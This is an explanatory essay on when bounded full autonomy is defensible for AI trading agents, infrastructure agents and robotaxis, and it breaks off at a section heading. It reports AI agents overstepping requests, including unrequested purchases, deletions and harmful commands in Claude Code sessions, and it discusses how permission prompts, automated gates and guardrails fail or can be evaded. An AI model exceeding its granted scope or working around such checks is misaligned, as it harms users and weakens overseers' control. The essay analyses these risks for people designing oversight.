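# Autonomous Trading, Infrastructure Management and Vehicle Control: When Full AI Autonomy Is Defensible

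## What full autonomy means in trading, infrastructure and driving

For decades, computers have acted without a person approving each step. Trading programs send orders to stock exchanges, and control software in data centres restarts machines that have stopped responding. More recently, driverless cars have begun carrying paying passengers in American cities. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now also place trades in a customer's brokerage account or repair a fault in a cloud service.

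*Bounded full autonomy* means that a system chooses and carries out its actions without human approval for each one, but only within limits that people set and the system cannot change. Anyone who defends this arrangement has to show that the limits hold and explain what happens when the system goes wrong within them. Both depend a good deal on what the system does from moment to moment.

### The action loop

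Trading programs, infrastructure software and driverless cars all run the same basic loop. The system observes its surroundings, decides on an action, acts, and observes the result, which informs the next decision. Full autonomy means that no person reviews a decision before the system acts on it.

A trading program might have to buy 10,000 shares over an afternoon without pushing up the price. It reads the current quotes and finds sellers offering 300 shares at $50.10 and another 500 at $50.12. It sends a limit order to buy 300 shares at no more than $50.10. The broker's computers check the order against the account's funds and limits, then pass it to the exchange, where a matching program pairs it with waiting sell orders. The trading program then receives a message reporting how many shares it bought, perhaps all 300, or only 200 because another buyer got there first. It subtracts that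 number from the shares it still has to buy, reads the new quotes, and either sends another order or waits.

Replacing a failed server follows the same pattern. Suppose a website runs on twenty identical servers behind a load balancer, a program that spreads visitors' requests among them. Every ten seconds a monitor sends each server a test request, and server 14 fails to answer three in a row. The control software takes server 14 off the load balancer's list, starts a fresh server from a stored copy, waits until it answers its own test requests, adds it to the list, and resumes testing. The diagnosis may be wrong. If the fault was in the network, the software has discarded a healthy server, which does little harm once but takes down the website if it happens to all twenty.

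In a driverless car the loop runs much faster. Suppose the car must move one lane to the right before a junction. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) measure the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. Prediction software estimates where each one could be over the next few seconds. A planning program compares possible paths and selects one that fits between a van and a motorcycle, and the control software signals and begins to steer. New measurements arrive many times a second throughout the manoeuvre. If the motorcycle speeds up, the planner drops the path and the car stays in its lane.

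### Rules, learned controllers and LLM agents

Very different kinds of software can make the decision in the middle of that loop. The oldest kind is fixed automation, which follows rules that people wrote, such as "after three missed tests, replace the server". In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers define and measure agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) describe systems that use such condition-action rules and have no internal model of the world. They repeat an old objection that these systems can act only in situations their designers considered in advance. But that limitation also appeals to people who have to vouch for the system, because a reviewer can read the rules.

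A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote down. It can handle situations its designers never listed, but its range of actions is usually narrow. A driving system, for example, can do little more than steer, accelerate, brake and signal.

An LLM agent is a large language model that uses tools to observe, decide and act in a loop. The tools can be anything software can operate, from a brokerage account to a cloud platform's command line, so an agent can take a wide range of actions. Industry definitions vary. Lassiter and Bent cite OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which would also cover a simple script that replaces servers. Anthropic's definition is more useful for distinguishing agents from such scripts because it requires that LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

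In late 2026, learned controllers mainly do the driving in autonomous cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has also described a vision-language component for unusual scenes, but the whole system still outputs a path for one car. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October, with 20,000 planned by the end of 2027. In California alone, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or roughly 357,000 a week, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles carried no passenger, so ride counts understate how much driving the software does among other people on the road.

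Infrastructure uses all three kinds of automation. Software following fixed rules replaces most failed servers, and Google handed the cooling of some data centres to a learned controller in 2018. LLM agents are newer, and their largest deployment with public figures is Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Microsoft (2026) reported in August that the agent covered more than 3,000 of the company's internal services and had processed over 1.5 million incidents, with "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention.

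That percentage is an upper limit, and Microsoft's earlier figures give some reason for caution. FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026), a Japanese technology blog's reading of the company's announcements, points out that Microsoft described the same count of 35,000 incidents as "mitigated" in March and "handled autonomously" in April, without defining either term. Microsoft might count an incident as handled when the agent only diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The figures are good evidence that the agent is widely used, but weaker evidence of how often it makes repairs on its own.

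The diagnosis itself may also be wrong. Alex Palcuie, who works on reliability at Anthropic, told the QCon London conference in 2026 that language models are superhuman at reading logs but still struggle to tell causation from correlation when looking for the root cause of a fault. Palcuie (2026), in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, concluded that they cannot yet replace human judgment in incident response. Models have improved since then, but the weakness matters here because a repair aimed at the wrong cause makes another change to a system that is already failing.

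Banks, funds and market makers have long used fixed and learned programs to send trading orders. LLM agents arrived in ordinary customers' accounts only in 2026. *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (Chmiel, 2026) cites an industry count of at least ten brokers and platform vendors that connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of the year. Robinhood (2026), an American retail broker, said in September that over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents and that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day if all of the use came from those accounts, but a use can be a price lookup, so the figures don't show how many trades the agents made.

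Customers in that group connected their own agents. Robinhood has also announced agents built into its app. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models for these agents. The headline was slightly premature, since Robinhood still listed the feature as "coming soon" that day.

### The scales of autonomy

The best-known scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels:

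- **Level 0:** the human does all the driving, with warnings or momentary help at most.
- **Level 1:** the system controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the system controls both, while the human watches the road and remains responsible for reacting.
- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving under stated conditions, but a human must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it, and brings the car to a safe condition by itself if it cannot continue.
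- **Level 5:** the system can drive anywhere and in any conditions that a human driver could manage.

Waymo's cars are Level 4, one level below what SAE calls full automation, although most people would call a car with an empty front seat fully autonomous. Level 4 cars already drive without a human driver, so Level 5 only removes the boundary on the conditions in which they can do so. Bounded full autonomy in general therefore corresponds to Level 4.

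Trading and infrastructure have no SAE levels, and the analogy with driving applies only in part. It is useful for asking who takes over. A trading agent that runs while its owner sleeps, or software that replaces servers overnight, has no human on standby, so it needs to be able to stop safely by itself, as a Level 4 vehicle can. The SAE scale has no level for a person who approves each action. A driver couldn't approve every steering command, but a customer can approve each trade and an engineer can approve each repair.

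*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale of autonomy on the user's role. Its example keeps the model, the tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same and varies only what the user does. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for help, such as suggesting search terms. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any part. When the user is a *consultant*, the agent leads and asks for preferences and direction. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear, or needs a password or consent for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

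One product can occupy two places on this scale. A Robinhood customer who keeps the default per-trade approval setting on is an approver, while one who turns it off is close to an observer. Azure SRE Agent offers a similar choice. *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories* (msandbu, 2026) describes a set-up screen that offers "review" or "autonomous" as the permission, and notes that subordinate agents under the same identity can run in either mode. An engineer who reviews is an approver, and one who selects autonomous mode is roughly an observer, as is the engineer whose rules replace failed servers overnight. A Waymo passenger is also near the observer end.

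These deployments only approximate Feng and colleagues' observer level, because an observer in their definition cannot give any input. A Waymo passenger can change the destination or ask the car to pull over, and Waymo's remote staff can answer a question about a confusing scene. The Robinhood customer can restore approvals at any time. Feng and colleagues think the risks of a pure observer-level agent may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments such as simulations, and for work so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. Chmiel reports that the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, commissioned by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, also expects people to move from operating AI tools to observing them. Its observers set the limits as well as monitoring the outcomes, which describes current practice better than Feng and colleagues'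 definition does.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, advises against deploying AI agents at Level 5 of its own autonomy scale. A firm that follows this advice would deploy nothing above Level 4, whether it runs driverless taxis, a repair agent in autonomous mode or a trading agent with approvals turned off. Both this advice and the SAE scale support the view that autonomy is defensible only within set limits.

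In all of these cases, people set the system's goals. The passenger picks the destination, and Waymo picks the city. A Robinhood agent trades within the customer's strategy and limits, using only the money in a dedicated account. But choosing means is harder to separate from choosing goals for an LLM agent than for a car. Robinhood plans a feature for standing instructions, and one of its examples is a continuous overnight strategy that looks for opportunities while the customer sleeps. The agent would have to decide what counts as an opportunity and how much risk it justifies, which many investors would regard as part of the goal. Vaguer instructions leave more of these decisions to the agent, so the customer has to rely more on the limits to constrain it.

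### What a system can do and what it may do

Switching off approval on the Robinhood or Azure agent does not make the model any better at trading or repairing servers. Feng and colleagues argue on these grounds that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends on the range of actions the system can take. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run all day unsupervised, so it would have high autonomy but hardly any agency.

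Two Microsoft systems show how widely agents that do similar work can differ on that second measure. In *SuperDRI*, Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues describe an agent of the same name that troubleshoots cloud databases using a map of problems and diagnostic steps learned from over 1,300 past incidents. It explores the map and writes its own queries without supervision, but the queries are read-only, so a bad one wastes time without changing the database. By contrast, Microsoft says customers can use Azure SRE Agent to automate any operation they could perform through Azure's command-line interface, including operations on storage, networks and databases.

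Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a procedure for ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers first assess what a system can do, on a scale from C1 to C5. They then decide what it may do, on a scale from A1 to A5, starting at the highest level its capability supports and moving down until the risk is acceptable. At A3, a human supervises, and every action needs approval, a way to undo it or some other means of limiting the damage. At A4, people set the goals, success criteria and guardrails beforehand but don't approve individual actions, which is equivalent to bounded full autonomy. At A5, they authorise a policy and delegate all operating decisions. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

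Both of the deployed systems they describe are given less autonomy than they are capable of handling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole job from a single request (C4), but the company limits it to A3 because a badly run reload of missing data can corrupt everything that depends on it. The other helps engineers interpret some 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but the company lets it only advise (A2), because nobody has an independent record to check its conclusions against and a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be removed once it is down the well.

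The procedure limits a system's permission to act according to its capability, which suits older automation badly. A rule that replaces dead servers does no reasoning or planning, so it would rank at C1 at best, and the procedure allows a C1 system to act only when a person calls on it. Yet such rules routinely act unprompted, which is sensible because their task is narrow. Zheng and colleagues mention in passing that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, but their pairing of the levels does not allow this. Feng and colleagues handle the case better because they accept that a weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

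Their proposal for measuring autonomy has a different problem. They would give an agent a set of tasks, first with no help and then with increasing help, and assign its level by the least help it needs to succeed. This measures how much an agent *can* do alone but not what someone has allowed it to do, although their main argument is that the two are independent. For a deployed system, the permission settings are better evidence.

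### How the domains differ

In the drilling-data case, Zheng and colleagues count the system's repairs as reversible, but also warn that a repair can corrupt the data downstream. These claims are consistent because undoing a technical change (action reversibility) is different from undoing the harm that followed (consequence reversibility). An engineer can delete the reloaded data, but deleting it does not undo the harm if someone has already relied on a report built from it.

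Two other properties affect how bad a mistake becomes. Error containment means limiting how far and how fast the effects of a wrong action spread. Mitigation infrastructure is what is already in place to detect, stop, repair and compensate for errors, such as monitors, backups, response teams and insurance. The domains are quite different in all of these properties to begin with.

| Domain | Speed of action | Who bears the harm | What can be undone |
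|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Microseconds for professional programs; seconds or more for LLM agents | The account holder first, then trading partners and sometimes the wider market | An order that nobody has filled yet; after that, usually only an opposite trade at the new price |
| Infrastructure | Seconds to minutes | The operator, its customers and the people who depend on them | Most settings and software changes; deleted data only from a backup; lost service time never |
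| Driving | Fractions of a second | Passengers and everyone else on the road | A manoeuvre, until contact; an injury or death never |

The column on harm probably matters more for the ethics of these systems than the column on speed. A Robinhood customer who switches off approvals has chosen the risk, and the dedicated account limits the customer's direct losses in ordinary trading. A company that lets AI run its servers autonomously has also chosen the risk, though its users may not know. A cyclist next to a driverless car hasn't agreed to the risk, and a collision can't be undone with a refund or a restored backup.

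## The argument for acting without human approval

Having a person approve every action looks like the obvious protection against harm of this kind. The argument for removing that person runs as follows:

1. Approval takes time, and some tasks don't allow it.
2. People who review one action after another get tired and approve out of habit, so they catch few errors.
3. Good engineering can keep errors small and repair most of them.
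4. An autonomous system can therefore do less harm than a supervised one.

An autonomous system doesn't have to be free of errors to be defensible, only better than the same system with human approval. But slow or careless approval isn't enough to justify removing it. If errors are large and permanent, it may be better to improve the review or leave the task to people.

### The time that approval takes

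Nobody could approve each of a car's steering commands or each order from the fastest trading programs. LLM agents work more slowly, so it is less clear whether a person could approve each of their actions.

Measurements of approval delays are scarce, but *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) reports some from a trading agent of the same name. The agent has traded pretend money at live market prices since August 2026. When it proposed changes to its own trading strategies, its operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide. The quickest decision took 11 minutes, and the slowest, over a weekend, took 80.7 hours. Orders waited roughly 20 to 120 minutes, long enough for prices to move. One rule called for selling shares of the chipmaker Micron above $1,050, but they sold at $1,038.

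That delay cost about 1% of the sale price, which would ruin a strategy that trades on tiny price differences but would matter much less to someone holding shares for months. Zhang considers an overnight wait acceptable for changes to a strategy's reasoning, although the delay was one reason for trying the agent without approval.

Most of the delay in getting human approval seems to come from approvers being unavailable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions spent an average of 142 seconds doing so, about 8 seconds per action. A company with staff on shift could probably approve the replacement of a failed server almost as quickly. So human approval is impossible for steering and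 the fastest trading, but for much of what LLM agents do, it is mainly a staffing cost.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people reject dangerous commands when an AI agent asks for approval. Claude Code is an LLM agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August, it asked permission first by default. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent, and partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, in which a separate model examines each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

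Fatigue explains only part of this, since even fresh testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands. However, none of their own code was at risk in the test environment, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. Its figures from ordinary use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could be reasonable if nearly all the commands are harmless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do read some requests, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

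Permission prompts often don't contain enough information for a sensible decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 incident reports partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

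Yan's participants did much better with prompts in plain language. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, or about two-thirds excluding a fairly innocent phone call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. The session took about 11 minutes, so it is weak evidence about how tired reviewers would perform, and the errors differed from Anthropic's. Still, a catch rate more than four times as high suggests that the design of the review matters a great deal.

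Another group in Yan's experiment set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action, although Yan recruited some of its members after random assignment had ended. The result is a problem for bounded autonomy, which depends on people setting firm limits in advance. Ordinary customers may be reluctant to set such limits, in which case the company that supplies the agent would have to set most of them.

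*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects these failures to older research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It also revives what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, which it summarizes as "oversight degrades the overseer". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails.

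They recommend improving human oversight of agents rather than ending it, by planting known errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, giving reviewers breaks, presenting related actions as a batch, and reserving approval for decisions that need human judgment. The last is a form of bounded autonomy. Bainbridge's point also counts against removing approval altogether, because an operator who never reviews anything gets even less practice and may still have to handle an emergency.

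Anthropic compared human reviewers with an automated action gate, so its result supports replacing one check with another. It would not justify removing checks altogether, even if the reviewers had performed very poorly. The gate missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "arguably a regression" from careful manual approval, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

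The closest thing to direct evidence for the argument's conclusion comes from real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the automated check. A model graded the harm. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used each mode and for what.

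People can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. Interrupting works when a bad action takes a while to do damage, but it is too slow to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

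### A model of the losses

Whether autonomy does less harm than supervision depends on how large the errors are and how much of the damage people can repair. A simple model puts these together:

*expected unrecovered loss = number of actions × error rate × loss per error × unrecoverable share*

The loss per error usually grows until someone detects the problem or the loss reaches a cap. If a faulty trading agent loses $200 a minute from a $20,000 account and can't borrow, the loss reaches its cap after 100 minutes.

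Suppose an infrastructure agent takes 1,000 actions a month and 0.5% of them go wrong, which makes five errors. Each costs $200 a minute for 5 minutes, or $1,000, and the company cannot recover 10% of that. The expected unrecovered loss is 5 × $1,000 × 10% = $500 a month. (All of these figures are invented for illustration.)

If each action also carries a 0.01% chance of an irreversible $500,000 loss, perhaps because the agent deletes a customer database along with its backups, the expected loss rises by 1,000 × 0.0001 × $500,000 = $50,000 a month, a hundred times the expected loss from ordinary errors. Irreversible errors are 50 times rarer than ordinary ones, but each costs 5,000 times what an ordinary error costs after recovery.

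The company could easily miss this, because in about nine months out of ten the rare error would not occur and recorded losses would be around $500. Over a year, though, the chance of at least one such error is about 70%. Halving the time it takes to detect ordinary errors would save $250 a month, while halving the chance of the rare one would save $25,000.

To cut the rare error's contribution to $500 a month, the company would have to reduce its probability to one in a million per action or limit the damage to $5,000. Demonstrating a one-in-a-million rate would take millions of actions, so limiting the damage is usually more credible. The model therefore needs a separate limit on the loss from any error, however unlikely. This limit also matters because a company that could afford to lose $50,000 every month might not survive losing $500,000 in an afternoon.

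The same figures can be used to estimate a reviewer's value. At $60 an hour, the 8 seconds that Yan's participants spent on each action would cost about 13 cents. The table compares this cost with the expected loss that review prevents. It assumes that the reviewer catches ordinary and rare errors equally often and that delay causes no loss.

| Share of errors caught | Saved per action, ordinary errors only | Saved per action, rare error included |
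|---|---|---|
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts) | 2.5 cents | $2.53 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers overall) | 7 cents | $6.87 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants) | 30 cents | $30.10 |
| 89% (Anthropic's automated check) | 45 cents | $44.95 |

If only ordinary errors are possible, a reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers costs more than they save. If a rare catastrophic error is also possible, the same reviewer saves about fifty times their cost, and even an exhausted one is worth paying. Reviewer fatigue is therefore a weak reason to remove approval until the company has capped the worst case, when it becomes a much stronger one.

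The model leaves out several things, including correlation between errors. Clustering doesn't change the average harm if each error does the same amount, but errors often do more harm when they arrive together. A repair team that can handle five mistakes spread over a month may not cope with five in ten minutes. Copies of the same AI model may also make the same mistake in many companies at once, in which case no single company's figures would show the size of the risk.

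The model also adds up money gained and lost regardless of who loses it. If it were the only test, it would favour a system that saves its owner $60,000 by exposing strangers to $50,000 of expected injuries without their consent.

### The AllPath experiment

AllPath is useful here because the same agent ran first with human approval of its strategy changes and then without it. Each trading strategy is a file that contains the reasons for holding a position, the rules for buying and selling, the agent's permissions, and whether the strategy is active. Ordinary code compares the rules with market prices every 15 to 60 minutes and applies fixed limits to every order. After the market closes, a language model reviews the day and may propose changes to the reasons and the rules. Code prevents the model from changing its own permissions or turning a strategy on or off.

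From August 11 to 27, 2026, every proposal from this nightly review needed approval from the operator, who approved four and vetoed two. One approved change fixed a fault in the file, which expressed a position's target size as a decimal (0.2, meaning 20%) but its limits as percentages (12), so the limits had no effect. Both vetoed proposals passed every code check. They would have added purchases of chip shares near the current price after a rise, but the operator believed that chip shares move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, so readers can't tell whether the vetoes improved them.

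From the evening of August 27 until October 2, the agent's proposals took effect as soon as they passed the code checks. The system applied 56 revisions this way, each within about two minutes, and the checks rejected none. Thirty-two revisions affected the paper account, and 24 affected a second account that mirrored the operator's real holdings but could not place orders. A circuit breaker would have restored human approval after a large enough fall in an account's value, but it never tripped.

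The operator continued to approve changes proposed through a separate chat, and used that chat to undo some of the agent's work. Of the 19 rules the agent had added without approval, the operator later removed 11, after a median of eight days and a maximum of 17. Four of the 11 were the same exit rule, which the agent had added to four strategies on one night, so the removals represent at most eight separate mistakes. Zhang points out that the operator may have restructured a strategy for other reasons, so the removed rules may not have been mistakes at all.

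Zhang interprets this as oversight being delayed rather than removed, but the delay matters. When the operator vetoed a proposal, the bad rule never took effect. Without approval, a rule that the operator would eventually reject typically stayed in force for eight days, or more than 11,000 of the minutes used in the loss model. Better code checks of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because all the rules were well formed.

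Two other failures involved no disagreement about the market. At one point all four live strategies were in "draft" status for days, so the code wasn't monitoring them and their stop-losses (rules to sell if a price falls to a set level) were unarmed. Every screen displayed them as normal. Zhang doesn't link this to the autonomous phase, so it isn't evidence against removing approval. An approver might well have missed the problem, because a stop-loss that never fires produces no order to approve. The episode does weaken the claim that good engineering keeps errors small, since the stop-losses were off without anyone knowing.

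The other failure did happen during the autonomous phase. The broker's system returned a success message without an order number, and AllPath recorded trades that had never taken place, which used up five single-use rules. The operator found both problems by hand.

The experiment had only one operator, the paper's first author, trading with pretend money, so firm conclusions are hard to draw. The market changed between the two phases, and only 12 stock orders went through human approval, so the comparison is almost entirely about changes to rules. Zhang doesn't claim that either arrangement was safer. The experiment is better evidence of the kinds of error that get past automatic checks than of how often they occur.

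### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reject the argument's conclusion. They rank agents by how much control the model has over the running program. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code. They examine values such as accuracy, privacy and safety at these levels and conclude that the risks to people increase as people give up control.

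Their safety argument is that actions that seem safe one at a time can combine to cause harm nobody predicted. They also argue that an agent that can write its own code might find a way around a guardrail, because people design guardrails for situations they can foresee. An attacker who hijacks the agent gains all of its access, and people tend to trust a system that is usually right, even when it is wrong.

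Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy to weigh against these risks, and prefer systems that leave people some control. Their cautionary example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

A defender of bounded autonomy can accept much of this. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", whereas bounded full autonomy requires limits that the system cannot change. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) likewise consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited, and it reliably does what people want. They rate Waymo's cars one level lower, at "high autonomy",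 in line with the cars' place on the SAE scale. On this view, Mitchell and colleagues oppose autonomy without limits, which a robotaxi restricted to particular cities does not have.

This reply works well for software that can only replace failed servers, but it is less convincing for an agent with powers as broad as those of Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. Depending on its set-up, such an agent may be able to write and run new code, and Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels places any model that does so at the top, without mentioning constraints. Defenders who call the agent "bounded" have to show that its limits hold when it does something unexpected.

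Waymo's cars perform a narrow task, but as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out, their driving has real consequences for passengers and other vehicles. A cap on financial losses doesn't protect pedestrians, so the case for driverless cars has to rest on evidence that they injure people less often than human drivers do.

The weakest part of the objection is its reliance on human control. A year later, Mitchell and Ghosh themselves explained, with Passi, how supervising an agent can erode the ability to supervise it. The missile example doesn't show that routine approval works, because the people involved had independent information to compare and an extraordinary claim to check, a very different situation from clicking through the fiftieth permission prompt of the day. The example supports keeping people in charge of rare decisions with grave consequences much better than it supports making them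 approve every server restart.

The point about combinations of actions still largely holds. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying inside the permitted workspace. A limit on each trade doesn't prevent a hundred permitted trades from adding up to a ruinous position, although a limit on the whole account can. Other harms are harder to cap. An agent might assemble a damaging disclosure from documents it has permission to read, and the damage wouldn't be limited to the balance of an account.

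The objection is also strong when people who did not choose the system bear the risk, as hospital patients do when their records depend on a cloud service that an agent manages.

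## Limiting where the system may operate and what it may touch

Those patients have no say in what the agent does, so they depend on limits that other people set. The broadest limit is the *operating domain*, the set of conditions, places, assets and kinds of action for which someone has authorised the system. For vehicles, this is the operational design domain of the SAE scale. A system is inside its domain only while every condition holds. A car approved for dry city streets leaves its domain if it drives onto a freeway or if the street it is on floods.

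### Writing a domain down

A usable domain refers to things that somebody can check. The three specimens below are invented, and much shorter than a company would need.

For a robotaxi:

> The car may drive without a human driver on mapped public streets inside the city boundary, at any hour, where the speed limit is 45 mph or lower. It may not use freeways or unpaved roads, or enter any lane closed by signs, cones or a police officer. It may not start a trip in snow, in fog that cuts visibility below 100 metres, or during a flood warning. If these conditions begin during a trip, it must leave the affected road or stop in a safe place.

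For a trading agent:

> The agent may buy and sell only shares of S&P 500 companies. It may trade on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq during regular hours, using only the $20,000 in account B. It may not borrow, sell short or withdraw money.

For an infrastructure agent:

> The agent may read logs and measurements for the search and checkout services. In production, it may restart a server in either service or add up to five new ones. In the test environment, it may also install software and change settings. It has no access to the payments service or to customer data, and it may not change anyone's permissions.

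The trading specimen permits a short list of things and forbids everything else. This is usually safer than listing only what is forbidden, because then the designer has to think of every action that should be on the list. The robotaxi's domain can't be defined entirely by what is permitted, because a list of open lanes could be out of date by evening.

A limit set on paper may also fail in practice, as the AllPath trading agent's position limits did. Whoever sets a limit should therefore try to break it, for instance by ordering a forbidden share from a test account and checking that the broker refuses the order.

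### Enforcing a boundary and recognising one

Keeping a system inside its domain requires recognising when an action or situation falls outside that domain and stopping the system from going ahead.

Software permissions make it fairly easy to recognise a forbidden action and block it independently of the agent. If the infrastructure agent tries to restart a payments server, its request to the cloud platform contains the agent's identity, the command and the server's name. A separate access-control program checks that identity's permissions, finds none for payments, and rejects the request. The request contains everything needed to recognise the violation. A broker can similarly reject an order for an option, because the order has to name the option.

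Permissions limit which systems an agent can act on, but the effects of its actions can spread to other systems. For example, if the payments service depends on a search server, an agent that is only allowed to restart the search server can still interrupt payments.

A car's permanent boundaries can work like permissions. If the route planner's map excludes freeways, the planner won't choose one. But if a road crew closed a lane twenty minutes ago, the car's sensors have to detect the cones, and its software has to work out which lane they close. A steering command contains no information about the closure, so if the software gets this wrong, there may be no other check that can detect it.

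Recognising the boundary may not be enough either. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the incident and Waymo's response. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator of vehicle safety. Manufacturers supply the contents of these reports, so the account is Waymo's own.)

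That day, Waymo changed what the report calls the car's "approved scope of operation". It used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. In effect, the company could now enforce the boundary beforehand instead of relying on the car to respect it on sight. This is more reliable, but it also excludes many roads that turn out to be dry.

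### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). The expanded operating area included roads where crews close lanes at night and work on foot beside fast traffic.

In the first failures Waymo reported, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on April 11, 2026, and five more did the same on April 19. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall in June.

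Waymo gave two possible causes for the May entries: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better perception would help with the first problem but not the second, where the car detects the zone but treats something else as more urgent.

The June update was meant to fix both, and it also made the car slow down whenever it might be in a construction zone. Slowing down is sensible because it reduces the danger even when the car is unsure. Waymo also improved how its cars handle planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on June 16 and returning to freeways on June 25, and all its driverless cars had the update by June 29.

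By autumn the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these eleven cases.

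The thirteen known entries into closed lanes in the spring and eleven in the autumn show that repeated repairs had not made the boundary dependable. They don't show whether the software got better or worse, because Waymo's fleet was growing and the counts leave out the closed lanes that its cars avoided. Waymo reports low crash rates for its driving overall, but an average can hide a risk that falls mainly on road crews.

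### How California narrowed the domain

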